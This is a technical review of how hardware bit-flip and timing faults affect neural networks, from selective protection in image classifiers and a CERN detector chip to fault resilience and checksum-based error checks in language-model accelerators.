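*ESupNNet* (2026), a proposal for detecting errors in stored parameters, points out that this method requires two rounds of injection. The first must be statistically accurate enough to identify the critical layers, and the second must check that the protected design works. In the study by Libano and colleagues, the beam tests served as the second round. In the unprotected iris network, they also produced error patterns similar to those from the injections.

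### Duplicating single filters in image classifiers

Full duplication is common in safety-critical systems. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's self-driving computer, which had two complete chips with separate power supplies and control logic.

In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* (2021), Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues developed lower-overhead protection for seven ImageNet classifiers that use 8-bit integers. They assumed that error correction protects the memory, so they flipped single bits only in activations. Range checks help little in such networks, because normal values already fill most of the 8-bit range.

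The researchers chose to protect feature maps. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one convolution filter produces across the image. Single activations would be too fine a unit, partly because ResNet50 has 11 million of them. The important activations also change when an object moves within the image, but the same feature map still responds to it.

The vulnerability of feature map *i* is

$$V_i=\frac{\text{multiplications in map }i}{\text{multiplications in the network}}\times P_i$$

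where *Pᵢ* is the share of flips in that map that make a correct classification wrong. The fraction represents exposure, on the assumption that every multiplication is equally likely to go wrong. To protect a map, the network applies its filter twice and compares the results. Any difference reveals a fault, and the system can then repeat the computation.

Estimating *Pᵢ* for each map takes many injections because most flips do not change the predicted class. Mahmoud and colleagues injected 12,288 faults into every map to obtain reference values, a total of 855 million faults across the seven networks. They then found a faster measure, the average change in the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is faster because runs without a misclassification also provide information. For example, if a flip lowers the probability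 of "car" from 83% to 58%, the prediction is still correct, but the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.54. This measure needed 3.2 times fewer injections on average to come within 1% of the reference ranking (2.5% for VGG19), and 9.4 times fewer in ResNet50.

The most vulnerable third of the feature maps accounted for more than 76% of the total vulnerability, and these maps were spread over many layers. The researchers also developed a second protection method, which reruns the whole network when its two highest class probabilities are close together, because a small error can then easily swap the top two classes. When the gap between the two probabilities was below 0.01, a random flip changed the prediction 11.9% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% over all images.

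| Protection | Harmful faults caught | Extra multiplications, average | Lowest of the seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicating feature maps | 90% | 62% | 29% (SqueezeNet) |
| Rerunning uncertain images | 90% | 17% | 9% (ResNet50) |
| Both together | 99.78% | 48% | about 21% (ResNet50) |

Duplicating randomly chosen maps would need about 90% more multiplications to catch 90% of the harmful faults. Careful selection reduces that overhead by about a third on average. Rerunning images with uncertain outputs adds much less computation, but the amount depends on the input, and a series of unfamiliar images could trigger a rerun almost every time.

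The selection rule for feature maps could also be improved. Mahmoud and colleagues protect the maps with the highest *Vᵢ* first. Since they also measure overhead in multiplications, *Vᵢ* divided by overhead is proportional to *Pᵢ* alone. Ranking the maps by *Pᵢ* would therefore reach the same coverage with equal or lower overhead, apart from small differences because the network has to duplicate whole maps.

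On an embedded NVIDIA GPU, the combined design increased running time by only 1.6% on average, probably because the extra work used otherwise idle hardware. On a CPU, the increase was 7.7%. Both figures include the duplicated filters but not the reruns.

The ranking of feature maps by vulnerability hardly depended on the type of error. In AlexNet, the total vulnerability was 0.0062 for single-bit flips in 8-bit values and 0.0155 when random floating-point values replaced the correct ones, but each map's share of the total stayed almost the same. These errors all stayed within the normal range of values, so the result may not hold for the very large errors that floating-point flips can produce.

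*HarDNN* also tested six ways of ranking feature maps without injecting faults. Some use the largest activation or the range of activations in a map, and others use derivatives. One derivative-based method squares each activation's effect on the difference between two class scores and divides it by the square of that difference, which resembles the first-order condition for a changed prediction. For ResNet50, 2,048 injections per map took 35.5 hours, while ranking by gradients took 2.5 hours. But Mahmoud and colleagues reported in 2021 that none of the six was accurate enough, and continued to use injection.

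### A chip next to a particle detector

The ECON-T is a chip for the CMS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where collisions generate about 40 terabytes of data per second. *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression* (2021) describes its network, which compresses particle detector readings using one convolution layer and one fully connected layer. The designers planned for a total radiation dose of up to 200 megarads.

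*FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) uses this network to test a tool that ranks weight bits by sensitivity. The network has 2,120 weights of 6 bits each, or 12,720 bits in all. It must fit into 4 square millimetres and process a new input every 25 nanoseconds. The radiation around it is about a thousand times as strong as in space.

Only the weights need protection, because the chip computes each result in a single clock cycle and keeps activations no longer than that. The weights stay in place for four hours until the system reloads them. In that time the chip processes about 580 billion inputs, so a single flipped weight bit can affect hundreds of billions of results.

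The designers triplicate all the network's parameters, according to *Smart sensors using artificial intelligence for on-detector electronics and ASICs* (2022). Because this requires two extra copies of every weight, Weng and colleagues investigated whether protecting only some of the bits would be enough.

They flipped each of the 12,720 bits in turn and ran the network on 20,000 inputs each time, for a total of about 254 million runs. They measured the error with the earth mover's distance, which compares the distribution of energy in the original readings with that in the readings reconstructed from the compressed data. Without faults, the average distance was 1.10. A bit counted as sensitive if flipping it raised the distance at all, and 63.5% of the bits did. The top bit of each weight, which stores the sign, accounted for 71% of the total increase. Protecting only these top bits would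 prevent most of the damage with a sixth of the overhead of protecting every bit.

The researchers then simulated four hours of radiation by flipping 960 random bits, and repeated this 14,000 times. With all the sensitive bits protected, the error did not rise in any run. Triplicating only these bits would reduce the total number of stored bits by 24%, from 38,160 to 28,880.

The simulation assumed that protected bits never flip, but triplicated bits can still fail. After 960 flips among 12,720 bits, each copy of a bit has roughly a 7% chance of being wrong. If nothing repaired the copies, at least two of the three would be wrong for about 1.4% of the bits, and the voter would choose the wrong value. The chip therefore needs to restore damaged copies regularly as well as vote on them.

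Weng and colleagues also tested a smaller and a larger version of the network.

| Version | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Error without faults | Stored bits if only sensitive bits have three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,240 | 10,240 (100%) | higher than medium | 30,720 |
| Medium | 12,720 | 8,080 (63.5%) | 1.10 | 28,880 |
| Large | 61,344 | about 4,000 (6.5%) | 0.81 | about 69,000 |

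The large version has the fewest sensitive bits and compresses most accurately, but even with selective protection it needs more than twice as much memory as the other two. The medium version needs slightly less memory than the small one, because fewer of its bits need extra copies.

### Ranking bits by slope and curvature

Testing every bit is practical for 12,720 bits but not for a network with millions of weights. Derivatives offer a cheaper estimate. When faults change the weights, the loss *L*, which measures the network's error during training, changes by about

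$$\Delta L\approx g^{\mathsf T}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$$

The vector δ contains the change in each weight. The gradient *g* contains the first derivatives of the loss, which give its slope with respect to each weight. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how quickly these slopes change and so measure the curvature of the loss. For a flip in weight *i* alone, the formula reduces to

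$$\Delta L\approx g_i\delta_i+\tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2$$

Training pushes the average slope towards zero, so the curvature term often matters more. In the medium ECON-T network, the six bits of a weight are worth −2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Flipping the top bit changes the weight by 32 times as much as flipping the lowest bit, so its curvature term is 1,024 times as large.

*FKeras* does not calculate this estimate for each bit. It uses the Hessian to give each weight a score:

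$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot\theta)\,v_i$$

Here θ is the vector of all weights. The eigenvectors *vᵢ* are the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are the curvatures in those directions. If the sum included every eigenvector, it would equal *Hθ*, the Hessian multiplied by the weights, so the score approximates that product. The tool finds the leading eigenvectors iteratively without writing out the full matrix, and its running time is proportional to the number of weights.

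The tool then ranks the top bits of all the weights by score, followed by all the second bits, and so on down to the lowest. Weng and colleagues compared this ranking with the measured effect of each flip. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. Ranking by bit position alone puts all the top bits first and leaves the weights in their stored order.

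| Network | All bits, position alone | All bits, curvature score | Top bits only, gradient score | Top bits only, curvature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T, small | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| ECON-T, medium | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ECON-T, large | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Classifier of small photographs | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Over all bits, the curvature score is barely better than position alone. It is more useful for choosing which weights should have their top bit protected. Among the top bits in the medium network, position alone reaches a correlation of only 0.30. The paper gives the curvature score's correlation there as 0.75 in one place and 0.51 in another.

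Even with a correlation of 0.75, the ranking puts many bits out of place. To find all of the most damaging 1% of bits in the medium network, an engineer would have to test about the first 18% of the ranking. One reason is that the tool ranks bit positions in a fixed order, so second bits always come below top bits, even though some second bits do more damage than many top bits.

The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding which bits to test first than for replacing the tests. The successful protection experiment also used the exhaustive injections to identify the sensitive bits, so it does not show that protection based on the curvature score would work equally well.

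The estimate is unreliable for large flips because it uses the slope and curvature at the trained weights and ignores how they change further away. Suppose the loss is *w*²/(1 + *w*²) and the trained weight is 0. The slope there is 0 and the second derivative is 2, so the estimated increase is δ². For a change of 1/16, the estimate and the true increase are both about 0.0039. For a change of 2, the estimate is 4 but the true increase is 0.8. A large change can also switch ReLUs on or off, as large activation errors do.

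In floating point, a flip can change a weight by 10³⁷, so the curvature near the trained value is almost no help in estimating the damage. In the medium ECON-T network, the largest change is only 2. Ranking also requires only the right order, so the score can work fairly well for top bits even where its estimate of the damage is far off. The score's correlation is weakest for the lowest bits, at 0.10 in the medium network, but flipping these bits has so little effect that their order hardly matters.

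### Is a whole layer too large a unit?

In many networks, protecting a whole layer wastes effort on parts that rarely cause failures. The vulnerable feature maps in ResNet50 are spread across its layers, and in the ECON-T's network, which has only two layers, faults in the top bits cause most of the damage.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues flipped bits in a U-Net, an image-segmentation network that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class such as road, vegetation or sky. The network has 31 million parameters, stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The most sensitive were the scale factors, called gamma, that batch normalization applies to each channel. They lie between 0.1 and 2, and those of 1 or more become infinity or "not a number" when their top exponent bit flips.

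If the U-Net's layers have the usual widths, it has only about 6,000 of these factors, or 0.02% of its parameters. Keeping three copies of each would take almost no memory, but protecting every layer that contains them would mean protecting nearly the whole network.

Other researchers protect individual neurons or parameters. In *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues triplicated only the neurons that contribute most to the output of two classifiers, a ResNet and a DenseNet. The networks became more robust but needed more memory and ran slightly slower. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) chooses which parameters to triplicate using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to find what contributed most to it.

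The main disadvantage of small units is that measuring them all takes many more fault injections. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) calculated that estimating a large layer's failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 injections. At that precision, ResNet50's 53 convolution layers would require about half a million injections, and its 26,560 feature maps about 255 million.

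Small units can also be harder to protect. On the FPGA, each layer had its own region, so copying a layer was straightforward. Protecting scattered weights requires extra wiring or a list of their positions, and these can also suffer faults. It therefore makes sense to protect a whole layer when the hardware already separates the layers or when most of a layer's parts are about equally sensitive.

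The measurements apply only to the network tested. Ruospo and colleagues permanently set single weight bits to 0 or 1 in LeNet, a digit classifier, and in Tiny YOLO, which detects objects. In LeNet, harmful faults were about 50% more common in the convolution layers than in the fully connected ones. In Tiny YOLO, only the first convolution layer stood out. One of the seven images used to test Tiny YOLO, a crowded scene with several horses, produced far more failures than the others, especially when the faults were in the first layer.

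Tiny YOLO's profile partly reflects the choice of test scenes because so few images were used. Ruospo and colleagues warn that engineers must analyse each network separately and that even updating its weights could change the result. After retraining, a chip with one permanently triplicated layer could therefore be protecting the wrong layer.

Hardware with adjustable protection would reduce this risk. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a redundant accelerator for satellites, describes an earlier design whose duplicate circuits can switch between all performing the same task, for protection, and each performing a different one, for speed. Such a chip still needs area for the extra circuits, but it is slower only while the protection is on.

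## ReaLM, 2025: language-model components that feed a normalization step

A language model repeats the same few kinds of matrix multiplication in every block, so a chip can check some kinds strictly and others loosely. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well each of these components tolerates errors and designed a check that accounts for the differences. They wanted to save energy by running accelerators at a lower voltage, which makes some circuits finish too late. The resulting timing errors mostly affect the high bits of a sum, because those bits depend on carries from the bits below.

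### Flips in 32-bit sums

The researchers tested OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, two language models from Meta with 24 and 32 blocks. They used an 8-bit scheme that Xiao, Lin and colleagues presented in *SmoothQuant* (2022). It keeps softmax and normalization in floating point but converts the inputs of every matrix multiplication to 8-bit integers, using a step size Δ:

$$x_{\text{int}}=\text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|x|}{127}$$

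ReaLM injects errors into the finished 32-bit sums of the products. It leaves out memory faults because it assumes that error-correcting codes handle them.

| Comparison | Where the errors were | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Between blocks | all components of one block | bit 30 flipped |
| Between bit positions | one component, in all blocks | bit 10, 14, 22 or 30 flipped |
| Between components, during prefill | one component, in all blocks | bit 30 flipped |
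| Prefill against decode | all components, in all blocks | bit 30 flipped |
| Between components, during decode | one component, in all blocks | bit 30 flipped |
| Error size against number of errors | one component, in all blocks | equal errors of a chosen size |

Bit 30 is the highest bit below the sign and is worth about 1.07 billion. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the largest correct sum is 127 × 127 × 4,096, or about 66 million, so flipping this bit causes an error at least 16 times as large as any correct result. With step sizes of 0.05 for the inputs and 0.002 for the weights, the flip changes the real value by about 107,000. The comparisons between blocks and between components therefore show how the model responds to very large errors, and the results could differ for small ones.

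### Similar blocks, different components

The blocks differed little, although the earlier ones were somewhat more fragile. Xie and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but an error in an early block can affect more of the blocks that follow. All the blocks of a model are the same size, so size does not distort this comparison as it did for VGG16.

In both models, the output projection of attention (O) and the last feed-forward projection (FC2 in OPT, Down in LLaMA) were far more sensitive than most other components. The query, key and value projections (Q, K and V) and the earlier feed-forward projections (FC1 in OPT, Gate and Up in LLaMA) were much more resilient.

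The number of flips cannot explain this ranking. In LLaMA-2-7B's standard layout, Up produces 11,008 results per token and Down only 4,096, so Up receives 2.7 times as many flips at the same error rate. FC1 receives four times as many as FC2. Down and FC2 are therefore even more fragile per flip than the comparison at equal error rates suggests.

### How normalization spreads one error

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to normalization. The block adds the results of O and Down to its main vector, and a normalization step rescales this vector before the next matrix multiplication. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned gain γ:

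$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j^2}}$$

Suppose that a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1 and that every gain is 1. The root mean square is 1, and normalization changes nothing. Now a fault turns one entry into 1,000:

$$\sqrt{\frac{4095\times1^2+1000^2}{4096}}\approx15.7$$

Every correct entry shrinks to about 0.064, and the corrupted one becomes about 64. The 4,095 correct entries together make up only 0.4% of the squared length of the vector that enters the next multiplication. A larger error barely raises the corrupted entry, which cannot exceed 64 (the square root of 4,096), but it shrinks the others further, to about 0.0006 for an error of 107,000.

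Residual connections carry the erroneous value of 1,000 forward, so it also distorts that token's normalization in each later block unless one of them cancels it.

OPT uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, with nearly the same effect. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a single error raised the standard deviation from 2.83 to 6.30, enough to shrink the correct entries by more than half.

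For K, by contrast, the hardware converts the result back to 8-bit integers before using it. With a step size of 0.05, the largest value that fits is 6.35, so a corrupted value of 1,000 becomes 6.35, and the other 4,095 entries keep their values. This is consistent with the test of different bit positions, where damage levelled off at the high bits in components whose results are converted back to 8 bits.

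The conversion limits the damage only if the step size is fixed in advance. Xiao and colleagues also describe a dynamic version, which calculates the step from the current values. In that version, an entry of 1,000 would raise the step to 7.9, so every entry of size 1 would round to zero. K's resilience to flips in bit 30 is easier to explain if the step was fixed.

Softmax limits the effect of errors in QKᵀ, the component that computes match scores between queries and keys. If an error makes one score enormous, a token's attention output comes entirely from one other token, but only in one of the 32 parallel heads that both models use. If the error makes the score hugely negative, that other token is left out. Either way, the output is still a weighted average of normal value vectors, so its size stays normal.

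### Other evidence for the normalization explanation

Language models depend on this rescaling effect even without faults. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found two entries above 1,000 in the first token's vector in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba. They argue that such outliers serve mainly to scale down the other entries. Training an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model failed when they capped the main vector's entries at 100 or less.

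The gain for these outlier entries is often tiny, such as 0.006 where the average is 1, so the outlier contributes little to the next multiplication. A random fault is more likely to hit an entry with an ordinary gain. The fault then shrinks the correct entries and passes a huge wrong value to the next layer.

The ReaLM comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization, because O and Down also differ from the other components in that their results are not converted back to 8 bits. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, removed that difference by testing seven language models in float16. They injected faults into all the linear layers while clipping out-of-range values in all but one, and repeated this with a different layer unprotected each time.

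In GPT-J-6B, 0.29% to 0.38% of answers were wrong when the unprotected layer was Q, K or FC1, and 0.75% to 1.82% when it was V, O or FC2. In models with LLaMA's design, the critical layers were V, O, Up and Down. O and the last feed-forward projection are fragile in both the float16 study and ReaLM, but V and Up are fragile only in the float16 study. Conversion to 8 bits probably explains much of the resilience of V and Up in ReaLM.

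Sun, Zhu and colleagues propose a simpler rule that needs no fault injection: a layer is critical if no scaling step or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. The rule picks out O and Down only if normalization does not count as scaling. Excluding normalization makes sense given the arithmetic above, because it limits the corrupted entry but distorts all the correct ones.

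*CREATE* (2026) tries to weaken this effect by rotating the weights of a language model that plans tasks for an embodied agent. The rotation spreads large activations over many entries. At a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it raised success rates by 43% on one task and 40% on another. The researchers attribute the gains to individual errors skewing normalization less. But smaller peaks also allow a smaller quantization step size, so each flipped bit changes a value less, which may account for part of the gains.

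Huang and colleagues propose a cause besides normalization, relating a component's resilience to its dimensions. Chai and colleagues, however, found that LayerNorm was the least vulnerable component in their tests.

### Faults in the prompt and faults in the answer

O and Down remained the most sensitive components during decoding, but the model as a whole tolerated faults better then than during prefill. LLaMA-2-7B answers about 14% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly when there are hardly any faults. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell to 2.6% with faults in prefill but only to 13.2% with faults in decoding. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the key-value cache, most of which the model fills during prefill.

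The number of results exposed to faults probably contributes too, because at a fixed bit error rate, a long prompt has more results that can go wrong than a short answer does. Sun, Zhu and colleagues injected only one fault per run into the first pass of OPT-6.7B and replaced any "not a number" codes with zero. At most 0.41% of the answers were wrong, even when they flipped only exponent bits. The first pass took less than 9% of the running time in their tests, so they consider a random fault unlikely to fall within it.

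### A few large errors or many small ones

A total error of a given size can consist of one huge error or thousands of tiny ones. To compare them, Xie and colleagues kept the total fixed and varied the number of equal errors that made it up:

**total error = number of errors × size of each error**

In resilient components such as K, neither a few large errors nor many small ones did much harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely reduced accuracy. In sensitive components such as O, even a few large errors ruined accuracy, and the model stayed acceptably accurate only when the total error consisted of many small errors.

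A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, reproduces both patterns. It divides a total error *M* into *f* equal errors and measures the damage by the sum of their squares. Conversion to 8 bits caps each error at some value *c* in a resilient component, while nothing limits an error's size in a sensitive one.

$$D_{\text{sensitive}}=f\left(\frac{M}{f}\right)^2=\frac{M^2}{f}\qquad\qquad D_{\text{resilient}}=f\,\min\!\left(\frac{M}{f},\,c\right)^2$$

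The first expression always falls as the number of errors grows. The second rises while each error is larger than the cap, because each additional error then does the same amount of damage. It falls once each error is smaller than the cap, so the worst case is *f* = *M*/*c*. The table uses a total of 8,192 steps of the 8-bit scale and a cap of 128 steps.

| Number of errors | Size of each, in steps | Damage in a resilient component | Damage in a sensitive component |
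|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 67 million |
| 64 | 128 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 | 8,192 |

A single huge error is the worst case for O but nearly harmless in K. Errors in K do the most damage when each is just large enough to reach the cap, because a given total error is then divided into as many errors of that size as possible.

### Checking a multiplication with sums

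Checksum protection detects errors in a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984). It relies on the fact that adding up the results gives the same answer as adding up the weights first and then multiplying:

$$(XW)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=X\left(W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

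Take the small multiplication from the start of this reference:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.75&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of W add up to 0 and 1. Multiplying X by these sums gives the expected row sums of the result, 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which match the actual sums. If a fault turns the 1.75 into 5.75, the second row adds up to 5 instead of 1. The difference of 4 shows that the second row contains an error and how large it is.

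Column sums work the same way. The columns of X add up to 4 and 3, and multiplying these sums by W gives expected column sums of 2.75 and 0.25. With the fault, the first column adds up to 6.75, which is again 4 too high, so the error must be in the second row and first column. Subtracting 4 corrects it.

The check adds little computation because multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, and predicting one set of sums takes only *n*² more. For *n* = 4,096, that is 0.02% more multiplications, plus the additions. When there is no fault, integer sums match exactly, but floating-point sums can differ slightly because of rounding, so the check has to allow for small differences. Errors of +4 and −4 in the same row cancel, so the row check does not detect them.

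### Ignoring errors that do no harm

Repeating a multiplication uses much more energy than checking it. The classical method repeats it after every mismatch, which happens very often at low voltage, even though many of the errors would not affect the model's answer. For vision transformers, Xue, Liu and colleagues proposed *ApproxABFT* (2023), which repeats the multiplication only when the errors are significant enough. Xie and colleagues point out that *ApproxABFT* uses the total error, which does not distinguish one large error from many medium ones.

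Their own rule uses both size and number. The chip calculates the difference between each predicted and actual sum, and adds the differences to get a total *D*. It then counts the differences larger than 2 to the power θ, where

$$\theta=b-(a-1)\log_2 D$$

If the count exceeds a limit, the chip repeats the multiplication. Otherwise it keeps the result with its errors. Because *a* is greater than 1, a larger total lowers the threshold, so smaller errors are counted. The researchers fitted *a*, *b* and the limit for each component by injecting errors, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 0.3 or accuracy to fall by at most 0.5%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. In sensitive components, even one large error triggers a repeat.

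With invented values, the rule handles the three cases from the table as intended for a resilient component. In this example, *a* is 1.5, *b* is 27, the limit is 8 errors, and one 8-bit step corresponds to 2¹³ units in the 32-bit sum. The total is then 2²⁶ and θ is 14, so only errors larger than two steps count. The chip ignores the single huge error because a count of 1 is within the limit. It repeats the multiplication for the 64 medium errors and ignores the 8,192 one-step errors.

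This assumes that each error affects a different sum. If 32 small errors fall in the same sum, the chip registers one difference of 32 steps and may repeat a harmless multiplication. Errors with opposite signs can also cancel, making the total look too small. The experiments behind the rule used identical errors, so they do not show how often real timing errors would cause such mistakes.

### Energy saved in each component

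Xie and colleagues designed the check for an accelerator with 256 × 256 processing elements and a normal voltage of 0.9 V. The check adds 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power in one of two layouts, and almost the same in the other. For each component, they looked for the voltage that minimized total energy, including the energy used to repeat multiplications. The savings are relative to earlier protection methods. SV is the multiplication of the attention weights by the values.

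| Component | OPT-1.3B, best voltage | Energy saved | LLaMA-3-8B, best voltage | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.70 V | 28.68% | 0.71 V | 24.26% |
| K | 0.72 V | 23.11% | 0.72 V | 24.17% |
| V | 0.65 V | 35.83% | 0.70 V | 24.67% |
| QKᵀ | 0.67 V | 33.54% | 0.73 V | 19.46% |
| SV | 0.75 V | 17.44% | 0.66 V | 34.46% |
| O | 0.82 V | 3.38% | 0.83 V | 2.40% |
| FC1 (OPT) | 0.75 V | 15.01% | – | – |
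| Gate (LLaMA) | – | – | 0.78 V | 10.21% |
| Up (LLaMA) | – | – | 0.77 V | 16.56% |
| FC2 (OPT) or Down (LLaMA) | 0.83 V | 3.14% | 0.83 V | 3.12% |

For K in OPT-1.3B, timing errors at 0.72 V raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with the new check, so even a resilient component needs some protection at this voltage. The best earlier method used the least energy at 0.84 V. Energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone should save about 27% of the energy, close to the reported 23.11%.

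O, FC2 and Down save little because the chip can ignore so few of their errors. They also account for much of the computation. In the usual layout of LLaMA-3-8B, Down performs about 27% of the multiplications by weights and V only 2%. Weighting the savings by each component's share of these multiplications, and leaving out QKᵀ and SV, gives a whole-model saving of about 11% for LLaMA-3-8B and about 14% for OPT-1.3B. Both estimates assume that the chip can switch voltage between components without overhead.

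All the savings come from simulation. The researchers used design software to estimate the circuit's area, power and timing errors, and did not build the chip. They applied the same relation between voltage and error rate to every component, although timing errors also depend on the numbers being added. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reorders the weights of image classifiers so that running sums change sign less often. It cut timing errors 7.8-fold on average without changing the results.

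The check covers multiplications of one matrix by another, which occur in prefill and when a chip generates answers for many users at once. When a chip generates a single answer, each step multiplies a matrix by one vector. Accelerators usually do this in separate vector units, which the ReaLM design does not protect.

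## Language models, 2025: a corrupted weight against a corrupted output

ReaLM deals only with errors in computed results and relies on error-correcting memory to protect stored weights. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun and colleagues injected both kinds of fault into the same language models. Corrupted weights did more harm than corrupted results, partly because every token passes through the same weight and partly because the weight stays wrong until the answer is finished.

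### Over 13 million runs with one fault each

Every run contained exactly one fault, at a random place in the large matrix multiplications inside the transformer blocks. The researchers compared three types:

| Type of fault | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit activation fault | one bit of one output value | one pass through the model |
| Two-bit activation fault | two bits of one output value | one pass through the model |
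| Two-bit weight fault | two bits of one weight | the whole answer |

In text-generation tasks, the researchers injected the activation fault at one randomly chosen generation step. For a weight fault, they flipped two bits before the model began processing the input and flipped them back after it answered. They left out single-bit weight faults because they assumed the memory had ECC, which corrects them.

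The main models were Llama3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, and Falcon3-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute. The tasks were five multiple-choice tests, the GSM8K mathematics problems, translation from German to English, summarization, and questions about a given text. In the multiple-choice tests, the model scores the options without generating text.

### One wrong column or one wrong row

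A small example shows how differently the two faults spread. Three tokens, one per row, pass through two layers with weights W and V:

$$XW=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}=Y,\qquad YV=Y\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7&-1\\6&2\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

One fault adds 100 to the top-left weight of W, and the other adds 100 to the top-left value of Y.

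| Values | No fault | Weight 1 becomes 101 | Output 3 becomes 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 after the first layer | (3, 4) | (103, 4) | (103, 4) |
| Token 2 after the first layer | (4, 2) | (304, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Token 3 after the first layer | (4, 4) | (204, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Token 1 after the second layer | (7, −1) | (107, 99) | (107, 99) |
| Token 2 after the second layer | (6, 2) | (306, 302) | (6, 2) |
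| Token 3 after the second layer | (8, 0) | (208, 200) | (8, 0) |

Token 1 suffers exactly the same damage in both cases. The weight fault also corrupts the first column for the other two tokens, and the second layer then spreads the error to every value. In general, an error δ in the weight at row *i* and column *j* changes the second layer's output for every token *t* by

$$\Delta Z_{tk}=\delta\,X_{ti}\,V_{jk}$$

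An error δ in column *j* of one token's output changes only that token's row, adding δ*V*ⱼₖ to entry *k*. An error in a weight can affect every token's row because tokens share weights, much as image positions share a convolution filter.

Sun and colleagues show the same pattern in a real model by flipping the top bit of one number in the up projection of block 10. Yang, one of the researchers, traces the pattern in the talk *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, using a four-by-four matrix multiplication in which the error is a "not a number" code.

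An activation fault can still reach other tokens through attention, the only step that moves information between them. Sun and colleagues argue that the normalization before each attention part contains the error before attention can spread it, but Ko and colleagues argue that residual connections and normalization can preserve a corrupted activation across many blocks. Both can be right, because normalization limits how large the corrupted entry can be when attention passes it to other tokens, but the faulty token's own vector stays distorted, as in the ReaLM example.

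The largest errors behave differently again, according to a calculation that is not in either paper. RMSNorm usually squares the entries in 32-bit arithmetic, where squaring anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. Flipping the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 number can easily produce such a value. Dividing by the infinite root mean square then sets the token's whole vector to zero. A weight fault can do this to every token, rather than just the one affected by an activation fault.

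### One pass or every pass

The contrast between a row and a column matters mainly while the model processes the prompt. Each later pass processes only one new token, so X has a single row and either fault corrupts one value in the layer's output. But the weight fault recurs in every pass. With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 100, it corrupts 500 values in its layer's output in the first pass and one in each of the 99 that follow, for a total of 599, while the activation fault corrupts one. The weight fault can also leave wrong keys and values in the cache for all of these tokens.

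An experiment on written reasoning supports this account. Sun and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B work through GSM8K problems step by step and injected activation faults only into the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed, because the models could often recover from a wrong token. Weight faults lasted through both the reasoning and the final answer, and they reduced accuracy to roughly 90% of normal. Accuracy fell further when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

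Beam search, in which the model keeps several candidate texts and finally picks the most probable, made two fine-tuned models more resilient to activation faults than always taking the top-scoring token. Keeping two candidates gave most of the benefit. The researchers did not test beam search with weight faults, which would affect every candidate.

### What happened to the answers

Performance fell by 2.28% on average across all models, tasks and fault types. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with weight faults. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% on the same test. These are relative figures, so a drop of 13.09% would take a model from 80 correct answers in 100 to about 70.

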